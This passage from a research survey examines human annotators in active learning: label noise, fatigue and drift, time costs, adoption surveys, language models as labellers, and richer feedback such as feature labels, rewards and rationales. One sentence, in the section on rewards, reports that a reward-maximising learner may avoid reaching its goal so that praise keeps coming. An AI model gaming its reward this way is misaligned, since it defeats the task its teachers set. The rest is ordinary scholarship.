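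Theorists call a mistake persistent if the answerer repeats it whenever the question comes up. Angluin and colleagues point out that persistent mistakes are generally harder for a learner to deal with. If someone gives two different answers about the same email, one of them must be wrong, and repeating the question enough times usually shows which. Asking the same person again doesn't help with a persistent mistake, and asking someone else helps only if they don't share it.

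### Do answers get worse with time?

Two large studies seem to disagree about whether people's work stays consistent over time. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) examined about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and found that the quality of people's work hardly changed over months. Thomas and colleagues examined judges' ratings of Bing search results and found that they shifted with the hour, the day and the length of the working session.

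| | Hata and colleagues | Thomas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Describing images, writing questions and answers about them, checking other people's questions and answers | Rating web pages from "bad" to "perfect" |
| What they measured | Share of work that a majority of workers accepted as correct, or agreement with that majority | Average rating, converted to a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Period | Each worker's first task to their last, over three to nine months | Hour of the day, day of the week, time since the last long break |
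| Main result | 97.9 to 96.6 per cent for descriptions, 88.4 to 87.5 for questions, 88.1 to 89.0 for checking | Up 1.09 points per hour of a session; 6.5 points between the lowest and highest hours of the day |

Hata and colleagues expected a large decline. Their measure of quality relied on majority votes, which matched their own judgments on 98 per cent of 1,000 items. A fresh vote six months later gave the same result on 99 per cent of 15,000 items. Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by only about three points on average. The start and end figures cover workers who completed at least 100 tasks, and the typical one spent 6 to 23 hours on them, depending on the task.

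But these workers could stop whenever they liked. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the standard for accepting work. Workers who met the standard kept working at the same quality, and many who fell short left. Some of the stability may therefore come from tired or struggling people leaving before their answers got worse. Hata and colleagues also tracked accuracy from each person's first task to their last, so a slump in the fourth hour of every working day would not show up.

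Thomas and colleagues found that as a session went on, the judges worked faster, and their ratings drifted upwards and became more alike. They think the judges put less thought into each rating, because a tired person may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check. Hata and colleagues also found that workers became faster, but attributed it to experience, since accuracy held steady. Both explanations may be right, since it is fairly easy to check whether a caption is accurate, whereas a judge who drifts from "fair" to "good" has made no obvious mistake.

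Ratings rose only slightly as judges tired, by 1.09 points out of 100 per hour, so a four-hour session would raise the average by a little over 4 points. The time of day had a larger effect, with the lowest ratings between 2 and 6 in the morning, and the judges' personal standards had a larger effect still. After allowing for time in the session, the most generous judge's baseline was 79 and the harshest judge's was 7, and the baselines of judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by 13 points. The judges were trained, had passed a test and were paid by the hour, so Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among less carefully supervised workers.

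The first rating of a session also influenced later ones, though the influence faded after about ten ratings. Judges who started with "perfect" gave that rating 47 per cent more often in the rest of the session, and those who started with "bad" gave "bad" 9 per cent more often. The direction of the influence is less certain than its existence. Scholer and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an experiment where people who had seen twenty poor documents rated later ones higher.

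The order of questions matters in active learning because the learner chooses it. Thomas and colleagues recommend mixing the searches within a session so that consecutive documents clearly differ. Uncertainty sampling may instead present one borderline case after another. In both of these studies, people saw items in roughly random order, so neither shows whether a run of difficult questions tires people faster.

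### Learners that expect imperfect answers

If annotators differ in accuracy, a learner can estimate each one's accuracy and send its questions to the best. Settles describes a 2009 method of this kind that works as long as each person's accuracy doesn't change over time. Hata and colleagues report results that largely support that assumption, at least over weeks and months. They could predict the quality of a worker's last tenth of tasks from the first five, with an average error of 3.4 per cent. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* instead assumes that people do change, and proposes a recommender system that considers annotators' mood and fatigue when choosing whom to ask.

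Other researchers have asked what happens if the learner makes no allowance for mistakes. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling on three public datasets of breast tumours, banknotes, and gamma-ray telescope signals. He simulated mistakes that were either random or more likely on difficult examples, with difficulty estimated by a separate model. The average error rate ranged from 0 to 30 per cent, and no example had an error rate above 45 per cent.

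With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the course of learning. At a 30 per cent error rate, it was still ahead on average on all three datasets. On the tumour data, mistakes on difficult examples reduced the advantage by about a point more than random mistakes did, for error rates from 2.5 to 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, uncertainty sampling was level with random sampling on that dataset by the end of learning. On the other two datasets, whether the mistakes were on difficult or random examples made no reliable difference.

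Uy also investigated why mistakes on difficult examples might do more harm. Uncertainty sampling may simply collect more wrong labels, because it asks more of the questions that people get wrong, or a wrong label near the boundary may do more damage than one elsewhere. To separate these explanations, he gave the learner randomly placed mistakes in the same proportion as it had collected under the difficulty condition. The mistakes near the boundary were no worse, and on the telescope data they were sometimes less harmful. Uy cautions that this doesn't rule out extra damage near the boundary. If the harm does come from the number of wrong labels, asking a second person about doubtful examples makes more sense than abandoning uncertainty sampling.

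These results favour uncertainty sampling more than the calculation with bits did, but the two don't contradict each other. The calculation assumed a sixfold difference in error between two examples, and nobody has shown that people's errors differ that much. Uy's learner also started with 20 labels that were certain to be correct. The study's main limit is that it involved no people. Its "difficult" examples were difficult for another model, and people may get different ones wrong.

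*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) deals with the stage when the learner has only a few labels and a single mistake matters most. Many methods for this stage spread the labelled examples across the dataset rather than look for uncertain ones. The paper's framework extends these methods to allow for wrong labels.

All of this work treats a differing answer as a mistake. Gruber and colleagues reject that assumption and propose that a learner should allow for reasonable differences when it chooses the example, chooses the annotator and decides how to store the label. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) focuses on choosing the annotator. Its method selects the people whose answers will best reveal the range of views about a text, whereas the 2009 method would keep asking whoever seemed most reliable.

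The usefulness of an answer depends heavily on the approach. Suppose that 60 per cent of people find a joke offensive and 40 per cent do not. If the majority is right by definition, a person chosen at random is wrong 40 per cent of the time and, by the formula above, their answer carries at most 0.03 bits. If the aim is to learn how opinion divides, nobody is wrong, and 25 answers are enough to estimate the share who find the joke offensive to within about ten percentage points. A model that has learned this share correctly will still give the joke a 0.6 probability of being found offensive. That is close to maximum uncertainty, so uncertainty sampling will keep asking about the joke even when there is nothing left to learn.

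## Does letting the learner choose save people's time, or only labels?

Most of the savings reported for active learning are savings in labels. Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012) give a typical example in *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*. They trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits, using stored labels. In each round they gave it either twenty random images or the twenty it was least sure about. It needed 4,020 random images to reach 96 per cent accuracy, but only 2,020 chosen ones.

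Someone who pays annotators by the hour cares more about the cost per query, the time or money needed for a person to answer one question. Halving the number of questions saves nothing if each one takes twice as long. The table applies invented answer times to the MITRE label counts.

| Images | Labels needed | Seconds per label | Wait after each batch of 20 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,020 | 2 | None | 134 minutes |
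| Chosen, no harder than random ones | 2,020 | 2 | None | 67 minutes |
| Chosen, somewhat harder | 2,020 | 3 | None | 101 minutes |
| Chosen, somewhat harder | 2,020 | 3 | 20 seconds | 134 minutes |
| Chosen, twice as hard | 2,020 | 4 | 20 seconds | 168 minutes |

If people didn't have to wait for the system to retrain between batches, the chosen images would save time as long as each took less than about twice as long as a random one (4,020 / 2,020 = 1.99). The astronomy students needed 38.5 per cent fewer words when a committee chose their sentences, so they would save time as long as each word took less than about 1.6 times as long.

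Counting sentences can understate the work that active learning requires, because uncertain sentences tend to be long. Clancy and colleagues simulated active learning on three collections of text in which people had marked names, and nearly all the selection rules favoured longer sentences. Active learning beat random selection by a wide margin when they counted sentences, but by much less when they counted words. By that second measure, the rule that picked the least certain sentences did no better than random selection until it had used several thousand words.

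### Predicting how long an answer will take

If a learner could predict how long each question would take to answer, it could avoid the slow ones. Settles, Craven and Friedland tried this in 2008, as Clancy and colleagues describe. They timed people on several language tasks, including marking entities and relations in whole documents and, in a task called SigIE, only labeling stretches of text. They then trained a model to predict the times. On SigIE, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real times. Finally, they had the learner choose the examples with the largest expected improvement per unit of time.

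The learner did worse than random selection when it used predicted times, but better when it used the true times, which no real system would have in advance. Settles, Craven and Friedland blamed the poor result on the difficulty of estimating times for new material. Even a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and true times leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained, and a learner that looks for quick questions will tend to pick those whose times it has underestimated.

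Clancy and colleagues found annotation times even harder to predict. They asked eight coworkers, some of them beginners, to correct a model's attempts to mark the names of people, places and organisations. Passages that took one person a long time were often quick for another. The researchers' predictions correlated with the real times at only 0.75, even though they used information that no learner would have beforehand, such as how many corrections the person had made.

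They also cite two earlier timing studies. In one, twenty people labelled film reviews, and predictions of labelling time improved when the model took account of who was labelling as well as what the text was like. In the other, people corrected grammatical labels, and the number of corrections affected the time taken more than the length of the sentence did. This is a particular problem for active learning, because the examples on which a model is least certain are usually the ones where its labels need the most correcting.

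Another option is to limit the cost instead of predicting it. Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic (2013), in *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, designed a learner that interrupts people while they read. It shows only the first k words of a document and asks for a best guess at the label. It picks the document and the cut-off point that maximise

V − λk

where V is the expected reduction in the model's error and λ sets how much reading the learner will demand for a given improvement. In one experiment, showing only the first ten words gave the same accuracy after 5,000 words of reading as the usual approach gave after 25,000.

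But 5,000 words in ten-word pieces means 500 separate decisions. If people read four words a second, the shorter texts save about 83 minutes of reading, and ten seconds of thinking and clicking per decision would use up all of that time. Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues mention the burden of switching between documents but leave it out of their calculation. They also used a second classifier in place of a human reader, so their study doesn't show whether people would put up with being interrupted every ten words. Simon's teachers sometimes resisted even useful questions that interrupted their plans.

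### An expert and a novice

Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, had two people answer a learner's questions and timed every answer. Both were linguists who document languages in the field. They marked the grammatical role of each morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word) in texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language, using a set of 69 labels. One, the expert, was a native speaker of a closely related language and had worked extensively on Uspanteko. The other, the novice, had never worked on it and relied on an Uspanteko-Spanish dictionary.

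Baldridge and Palmer compared three ways of choosing the next clause to label: in order (as linguists usually do), at random, and by uncertainty sampling. They tested each method with and without showing the annotator the model's guesses. The two annotators each completed 56 rounds, labelling ten clauses for each of the six combinations in every round, so that practice would affect all six about equally.

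The table shows how much lower the model's error rate was, on average, than when the same person labelled clauses in order without suggestions. The comparison covers the first 12,500 seconds of labelling, or about three and a half hours.

| Selection method | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no suggestions | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Uncertainty sampling, no suggestions | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| In order, with suggestions | 6.3% | 10.2% |
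| Random, with suggestions | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| Uncertainty sampling, with suggestions | 14.5% | 11.2% |

Without suggestions, uncertainty sampling led to lower model error than random selection over the same amount of labelling time, by about 6 per cent for the expert and 7 per cent for the novice. This is good evidence that a learner's choices can save real people time, although the measured time did not include model retraining.

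Suggestions helped the novice when the clauses were chosen at random, but they made uncertainty sampling worse for him than random selection without suggestions. Baldridge and Palmer suggest that people who trust the model are easily misled on the clauses that uncertainty sampling picks. The expert gained little from suggestions but was not hurt by them.

Baldridge and Palmer write in their summary that the expert did best with uncertainty sampling and the novice with random selection and the model's suggestions. But in their own figures, uncertainty sampling without suggestions did slightly better for the novice, at 19.2 against 18.6 per cent. The best way of choosing clauses therefore depended on the annotator only when the model made suggestions.

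The learner's choices saved time even though both people were less accurate on the clauses it picked. Without suggestions, the novice's labels matched the original annotations 60 per cent of the time under uncertainty sampling and 74 per cent under random selection, and the expert's matched 61 and 70 per cent of the time. The expert deliberately labelled nearly 9 per cent of all morphemes as Spanish loanwords, a category the original annotators had not used, so each of these counted as an error.

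The study also shows that counting labels can be badly misleading. The expert averaged 4.1 seconds per morpheme and the novice 8.0. When Baldridge and Palmer counted morphemes, the novice's random selection with suggestions seemed to beat the expert's uncertainty sampling, but when they counted time, the expert was clearly ahead.

With only one expert and one novice, we cannot tell how much of the difference between them was due to expertise. Another beginner might have ignored the suggestions. Clancy and colleagues similarly argued that results which vary between two annotators may not apply widely.

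### Why MITRE left active learning out of its toolkit

Clancy and colleagues had planned to add active learning to MITRE's text annotation software. They decided against it and told MITRE's sponsors that they could not recommend it for cutting the cost of annotation.

Clancy and colleagues had eight coworkers each spend 35 minutes correcting whole documents and 35 minutes correcting separate passages, which is how active learning would present the text. The model learned more per word annotated from the separate passages. It learned slightly more per minute from the whole documents. A statistical test supported this, but they warn that the test assumes independent measurements, and theirs came from the same few sessions. All eight people preferred the separate passages, and many found them more interesting, so people may like a way of working that doesn't save them any time.

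The timed sessions compared passages with documents, but not chosen passages with random ones. Clancy and colleagues made that second comparison in simulations on stored labels. They had found that the number of corrections a person made predicted time better than the number of words, so they re-ran their simulations with corrections as the measure of effort. Choosing the sentences the model was least confident about now did worse than choosing at random. A second rule, based on the gap between the model's two best answers, did about as well as random selection.

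This measure is biased against active learning, though. It counts no effort for sentences the model has already marked correctly, although a person still has to read them to find that out, and random selection turns up more of these sentences. A fairer measure would count both reading and correcting, and the result would probably fall between the two simulations. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that active learning might succeed with other tasks, models or interfaces, and that 35 minutes was too short to show how people tire.

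They also objected that annotators have to wait between batches and can only work on separate sentences. Because there was no solid evidence of a saving, these drawbacks led them to decide against active learning.

### How many projects use it

By 2011, researchers had been reducing the number of training examples with active learning for two decades, according to *From Theories to Queries*, but few annotation projects used it. *A Web Survey on the Use of Active Learning to Support Annotation of Text Data* (Tomanek and Olsson, 2009) received 54 complete responses from people who had organised the labelling of text. Eleven of them had used active learning. Tomanek and Olsson suspected that even this overstated how common it was, because people who knew the method were more likely to respond.

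About a fifth of the reasons non-users gave were doubts that active learning would work for them or reduce their effort. Some expected to label fewer items but not to spend less time. Of the eleven users, ten said that it had met their expectations at least partly, and one was disappointed. In their few written comments, users complained mainly about the interface and the time annotators spent idle while the system chose the next examples.

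Others avoided active learning because they wanted labels they could use for several purposes, such as compiling statistics about a language. Examples chosen to train one classifier are a biased sample. In *Active learning*, a post on a blog about language processing, hal (2011) argued that anyone who wants to save money should keep their data and share it, and that random labelling looked much cheaper in the long run. A reader pointed him to experiments from 2004 on reusing such data, and hal took them to mean that changing models after active learning is a bad idea. If so, the saving must be weighed against the cost of labelling again when a better model appears.

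Adoption seems to have grown since then. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, 63 of the 144 people who completed the survey had used active learning. The comparison with 2009 is rough, because the new survey's organisers also wrote to 601 authors of papers on active learning.

The survey covered 33 projects since 2020 in which people had done the labelling. Those who ran the projects considered 91 per cent of them successful and thought active learning had been effective in 67 per cent. Twenty-eight of the 33 would use it again. Nine per cent complained that it had not reduced effort, fewer than complained about setting it up (21 per cent) or a lack of suitable tools (24 per cent). These are opinions, and probably few of the projects labelled a second, random set for comparison. A project could have succeeded without the learner's choices saving any time.

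Waiting seems to bother people less than it did in 2009. More than half said they would accept a wait of up to a day between rounds. If annotators can do other work in the meantime, the wait delays the labeling but wastes few paid hours. In the table of invented times, a 20-second wait wiped out the gain because it was too short for the annotator to do anything else. An overnight wait might waste less paid time, if each batch is large enough to fill a day.

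### Language models as labellers

When the newer survey asked in December 2024 and January 2025 what would change active learning next, people most often mentioned large language models that do some of the labelling. Most did not expect this to remove the need for people. Of the respondents who had run short of labelled data, 80 per cent thought that many problems would still need models trained on labelled examples, and only 30 per cent thought that artificially generated data was a workable solution for their own tasks. Few of the projects had gone far in this direction. Uncertainty sampling was still the most common selection rule, and only two projects used a model with a billion or more parameters. Much stronger models have come out since, so the answers may understate what a language model can label by itself.

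If a language model labels the easy examples, people will be left with the hard ones. The number of human labels could then fall sharply while the time per label rises, as in the lower rows of the table of invented times. Active learning users in this survey already named difficult cases as their biggest obstacle, ahead of coordinating several annotators.

A language model can also suggest labels for a person to check. Baldridge and Palmer's novice lost time when given suggested labels, but they came from the same model that chose the questions, so they were least reliable on the examples where he most needed help. A separate, stronger language model might correctly label examples that a small classifier is unsure about, and its suggestions would then help. On examples that are hard for both models, people would lose time as the novice did. Repeating Baldridge and Palmer's experiment with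 a modern assistant and more than two annotators would test this, as long as it counted the time people spend waiting.

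## What do people want to tell a learner besides labels?

Any of the people who taught the robot Simon what a house was could have explained it in one sentence, but Simon could only learn from labelled examples. Several researchers have let people tell a learner more than labels, or looked for signs that people were trying to.

### Advice for an email sorter

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave printed emails to 13 students who had not studied computer science. The emails came from an employee of the energy company Enron, who had sorted them into folders called Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Two standard programs had predicted a folder for each email, and the printout explained the prediction with a rule, a list of telling words, or a similar email from the same folder. The students first read 40 sorted emails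 to become familiar with the folders. They then spent 45 minutes checking predictions, thinking aloud and writing on the paper however they liked. The researchers used paper because people criticise a rough draft more freely than a finished product.

Amershi and colleagues write that this produced about 500 pieces of feedback. That figure includes every remark the researchers coded, including 94 compliments and 85 remarks that indicated a student had understood an explanation. Another 161 remarks suggested a change, and 100 were complaints without a suggestion. Stumpf and colleagues divided these suggestions and complaints into 331 changes the students wanted.

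| What the students wanted to change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which words or other features the program uses | 53% | Treat "changes" and "policy" as signs of Enron News |
| How much a feature counts | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| How the program reads the text | 10% | Treat different forms of a word as the same word |
| Combinations of features | 5% | Look for a first name and last name together |
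| Relations between emails or people | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other, mostly the learning method itself | 16% | Require as many words against a folder as for it |

A label would have conveyed none of this. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the two programs could fairly easily absorb 27 per cent of the changes, because these concerned words, weights or combinations and needed only a knowledge of English. Another 24 per cent also required common sense, such as knowing which words people use in business. The rest needed new research or facts about Enron. Language models now have much of the English and common sense that the programs of 2007 lacked, so they could probably use a larger share of the changes.

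The study shows that people can give this kind of advice, but it is weaker evidence that they want to. The researchers had asked the students to help make the predictions as good as possible, and someone sat beside them and handed them one email at a time. The explanations also influenced what the students said. Lists of telling words prompted 69 per cent of the comments about how much a feature should count, and similar emails prompted 63 per cent of the suggestions about combinations.

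The students' corrections were less impressive than their advice. They overruled the program on 28 per cent of the emails. The original owner's filing matched the students' choice on 22 per cent of all the emails and the program's on 6 per cent. After the corrections, accuracy was 71 to 72 per cent whichever explanation the students had seen. The better of the two programs had scored 75 per cent on the full set without help. The comparison is rough because each student saw only some of the emails and was sorting a stranger's mail into folders that reflected the stranger's habits.

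### Rewards as instructions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal gave people a much narrower way to communicate. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and uses numerical rewards to learn which ones to repeat. Eighteen people trained Sophie, a character in a kitchen video game, to bake a cake. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. People sent rewards between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The researchers told them they could not give Sophie instructions.

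Many people tried to use rewards to guide what Sophie did next, even though a reward in this kind of learning applies to what the system has just done. To detect this, the researchers looked for rewards that could only be about the future. When Sophie faced a shelf with an empty bowl on it, for example, the bowl gave people nothing to praise. Yet 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, apparently because they wanted Sophie to pick it up. The learning program did not use the information about which object they had clicked and applied the reward to Sophie's last action. If Sophie had just put down a spoon that it needed, the reward would have taught it to put down spoons.

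The instructions also said that clicking on an object meant "this is what I'm talking about". Someone could reasonably take that to include the next step, so people were not exactly disobeying.

Many people stopped rewarding particular objects as the training went on. They said in interviews that it did not seem to work, and they were right. A developer who looked only at how people use a finished system might conclude that they have nothing more to tell it, even if they had tried and given up.

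People also seemed to use rewards as encouragement. On average, 70 per cent of their rewards were positive, and most people already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to motivate Sophie, or that they stopped sending negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. Amershi and colleagues report that Knox and Stone confirmed this tendency in 2012 and found that it can do harm. A system that tries to collect as much reward as possible over time may avoid the goal if reaching it ends the task, because the praise would then stop.

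According to Amershi and colleagues, Thomaz and Breazeal later gave people a separate way to guide Sophie towards an object, and Sophie learned significantly better. Thomaz and colleagues had planned for people to mark an object in this version by right-clicking it, and Sophie would then try to choose an action that involved it. So at least some of what people had been trying to express was useful to the learner once the program could interpret it.

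In a 2011 study by Kaochar and colleagues, summarised by Amershi and colleagues, people taught a simulated drone to carry out missions. They could demonstrate, give feedback or provide an example of a concept, and they could test the drone at any time. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and people generally gave feedback after teaching the drone in some other way. A hidden person produced the drone's responses, so the study shows how people would like to teach a capable learner, but not whether a program could learn from such lessons. Amershi and colleagues don't give the number of participants.

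Answering label queries is close to giving feedback, because the person judges something the learner has presented. A learner that only asks for labels therefore limits people to a role that nobody in Kaochar's study was content with.

### Three kinds of question

A learner can get information besides labels by asking for it. Cakmak and Thomaz compared label queries with feature queries, in which the learner asks whether a property matters to the task, and demonstration queries, in which it asks the person to show how something is done from a given starting point.

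They began by observing how people ask questions when learning a task. Twelve people watched two videos of each of four invented tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to represent a sandwich. They questioned the experimenter and then performed the task. They asked about 41 questions each in 25 minutes. Of these, 82 per cent were feature queries, 14 per cent were label queries and 4 per cent were demonstration queries. Typical feature queries asked whether the way of gripping a block mattered, or whether the top circle had to be green. In 59 per cent of their feature queries, people pointed at something, held it up or acted out what they meant.

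The 82 per cent figure describes what people ask, which may differ from what they like to answer. Cakmak and Thomaz expected people to find the kinds of question they usually ask easy to answer, and tested this separately. The set-up also favoured feature queries. People could replay the videos freely, so they had little need to request another demonstration, and the researchers had asked them to avoid questions about the purpose of the tasks.

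In the second experiment, 18 people moved Simon's arm to teach it to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. After demonstrating each skill twice, they invited Simon to ask questions. It asked two label queries about the cereal, two demonstration queries about the salt and two feature queries about the drink.

| | Label queries | Feature queries | Demonstration queries |
|---|---|---|---|
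| Example | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | "Can I pour at different heights?" | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" |
| People who ranked them smartest | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| People who ranked them easiest to answer | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Seconds Simon took to ask | 14.1 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Seconds people took to answer | 3.3 | 7.2 | 24.1 |

People clearly thought that feature queries were the smartest. One explained that these queries showed a high-level understanding of the task, beyond the movements themselves. The ranking for ease is less certain, since differences this large would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people find it easiest to answer the kind of question they ask most. One person said that the label query was obvious, while the feature query "actually made me think".

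Label queries got the quickest answers, but Simon had to act out a whole pouring movement to ask one. Including the time taken to ask, a label query took 17.4 seconds, a feature query 16.7 and a demonstration query 31.4. Several people, none of them native English speakers, needed the experimenter to repeat a feature query. Without these cases, the average answer to a feature query took 4.1 seconds and the whole exchange 13.6. A faster robot would change the comparison, but answer time alone can be misleading when a question takes effort to present.

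Each kind of question went with one skill, so someone who found pouring a drink more interesting than salting a salad might have ranked the questions accordingly. The researchers scripted the questions in advance and Simon did not learn from the answers, so the experiment measured how people reacted to the questions but not which kind would have taught Simon the most.

The researchers had told people that they could say anything in reply. Even so, 17 of the 18 answered the label queries with a plain yes or no, and 15 did so for the feature queries. Some of them wrote in the questionnaire that they had doubted whether Simon would understand a longer answer, so the short answers don't necessarily mean that people had little to add. One had said yes to a way of pouring cereal and then wrote that it would only work with a full box. Another wanted to answer that the right height for pouring "depended".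 Like the people who stopped rewarding objects in Sophie's kitchen, these people adjusted their answers to what they thought the learner could use. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to interpret answers like "sometimes".

### How a labelled word changes a model

The value of a feature query depends on the task. When Simon asked about a small change to the house, such as replacing a small triangle with a large one, the answer revealed whether size mattered. Asking about size directly would have halved the remaining hypotheses in the same way. In text, however, a word can appear in thousands of documents, so a person who says that "inning" indicates baseball tells the learner something about all of them.

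In *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009) built a learner that asks about features instead of examples. They tested it with simulated and real users on two tasks in which a model labels each element of a sequence, such as the words of a text. Their learner did better than both a learner that asked for labels on examples and one that learned from labelled features without choosing them actively.

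Generalized expectation is one way to train a model on such answers. It turns each answer into a target for the model's predictions, such as that 95 per cent of messages containing "inning" are about baseball. Training penalises the model if its predictions on unlabelled messages differ from the target. But every labelled word adds another target to check against all the unlabelled text, so training slows down as people label more words.

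Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, wanted a method fast enough for people to use interactively. His program, DUALIST, shows documents on one side of the screen and columns of words on the other, with one column for each topic. People can label a document, click on words that indicate a topic, or type in words of their own. Underneath is a simple classifier that estimates how likely each word is to occur in documents about each topic:

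P(word | topic) = (m + n) / Z

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in documents that people have labelled with the topic, and Z makes all the words' probabilities add up to one. An imaginary starting count, m, is normally 1 so that a word the model has not yet seen doesn't get a probability of zero. If a person says the word indicates the topic, m rises to 1 + α. Settles set α to 50, so one click counts as much as fifty extra occurrences of the word.

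Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and nobody has labelled any messages yet. When someone clicks on "inning" under baseball, the word's probability under baseball becomes 51/10,050, or about 0.5 per cent, while its probability under hockey stays at 1/10,000, or 0.01 per cent. If baseball and hockey messages are equally common, a message containing "inning" is now about 50 times as likely to be about baseball as about hockey, ignoring its other words.

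DUALIST then spreads this information to words that nobody has labelled. It uses the labelled words to estimate the topic of every unlabelled message, then recalculates the word probabilities from those estimates, giving each unlabelled message a tenth of the weight of a labelled one. If "pitcher" often appears in the same messages as "inning", it becomes a sign of baseball too. On a collection of messages from 20 online discussion groups, this took 7 seconds of computing, compared with 327 for generalized expectation, which would have left someone labelling waiting more than five minutes for the model to update. But generalized expectation was often more accurate once there were more than 30 labelled words per topic.

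Settles tested DUALIST on five members of his research group. Each person used three versions of the program on three collections of text, for six minutes at a time. The versions were the full program, one that asked only about uncertain documents, and one that showed random documents. The full version produced clearly better models in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Its models often reached at least 90 per cent of the accuracy of a model trained on the whole labelled collection.

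People took an average of 3.2 seconds to label a word, 5.9 to type one of their own and 10.8 to label a document. In simulations on three of four collections, 90 extra labelled words improved the model much more than 100 labelled documents did. At these speeds, a person would need about five minutes for the words and 18 for the documents. On the fourth collection, news articles from Reuters, the extra words made the model worse. The simulated oracle had to label 100 words and ran out of good ones, so it offered "south" as a sign of company acquisitions. The real users spent most of the first three minutes on words and then turned mainly to documents, probably because they had also used up the obvious words.

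In the two comparisons where DUALIST showed no clear advantage, people used it in unexpected ways. One person typed four words for the film reviews and never answered the program's questions about words. Another only answered the program's questions, and 71 per cent of his word labels on a set of university web pages were for the "course" category, which he apparently found easiest. He labelled "instructor" as a sign of a course page, though it could equally indicate a staff page. The model became biased towards courses and made more mistakes.

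Five colleagues from a machine learning laboratory are an unusually good audience for this kind of tool. They had no training in the program, but they presumably understood what a labelled word would do to a classifier. Still, their answers affected a model, unlike the answers to Simon's questions about the soft drink, and Settles measured the result in minutes of people's time.

### The cost of saying more

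People who know less about classifiers find it harder to choose features. In a 2011 study by Kulesza and colleagues that Amershi and colleagues describe, people could ask a text classifier why it had put a message in a particular category, and then adjust its reasoning. The program might show a bar graph in which the word "job" counted more towards news than towards résumés, and the person could drag the bars to correct this. Most people made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all of them ran into difficulties. They struggled to choose which of the thousands of words to change, and to understand why changing one word altered the predictions for messages that seemed unrelated.

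DUALIST makes it easier to choose words by suggesting those it estimates will be most informative. It doesn't help people foresee the side effects of a change, such as how raising the weight of "job" affects every message containing the word. The students in Stumpf's study had a similar problem with words that counted against a folder, and none of them commented favorably on that part of the explanation.

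In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons measured how demanding different ways of teaching are. They recruited 144 people online. Half taught a program to land a spacecraft in a simple game, and the other half taught one to caption photographs. Everyone taught in four ways, answering five questions in each.

| Way of teaching | Spacecraft | Photographs |
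|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the craft | Type a caption |
| Categorizing | Give a flight a thumbs up or down | Give a caption a thumbs up or down |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two flights | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a flight | Mark the parts of the picture that justify a caption |

People rated evaluating as the most mentally demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use in both tasks, and it took them the longest. The researchers had expected effort to grow with the number of possible answers. The results for evaluating matched this expectation, but those for showing did not, since showing allows by far the most answers and was among the easiest. Sorting, which amounts to answering a comparison query, took longer than categorizing or showing in the spacecraft task.

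Another measure of effort gave a different result. While teaching, people also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slower reactions were supposed to indicate a heavier mental load. For the photographs, people reacted fastest while evaluating. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people may have had more chances to respond to the circle because the task took longer. The evidence that evaluating is harder therefore comes from people's ratings and the time the task took. The study did not check whether people gave better or worse answers when teaching in the ways they found harder.

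People's preferred way of teaching depended on the task, so probably no single kind of input suits people best across tasks. They liked giving demonstrations best for the spacecraft, but ranked it third for the photographs, where they preferred a thumbs up or down. Demonstrations also fared worse with Simon, where people had to guide a robot's arm through a whole movement instead of pressing four keys.

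In *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues tested whether asking people for the reason behind a label slows them down, as evaluating did. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, and some also had to give a rationale by copying two or three sentences from the page that supported their judgment. Both groups earned five cents per page.

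Workers who gave rationales were slower at first, but among workers who completed at least 20 tasks, the time per page fell until it was about the same with and without rationales. McDonnell and colleagues think people have to find the relevant passage anyway, so copying it adds little time. Practice may explain the contrast with the photograph task, where people answered only five questions of each kind and had little time to get used to marking the evidence. But workers who disliked copying text could leave, so those who stayed for 20 tasks may have been the ones who found it easy.

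Requiring workers to copy a passage as a rationale for each judgment also improved the labels. A single worker agreed with expert judgments of relevance 65 per cent of the time without a rationale and 80 per cent with one. For the combined judgment of five workers, agreement rose from 86 to 92 per cent. This comparison did not use the copied text, so the gain came either from people taking more care or from careless workers avoiding the task. Keeping only the judgments whose copied passages overlapped with another worker's raised agreement to 96 per cent.

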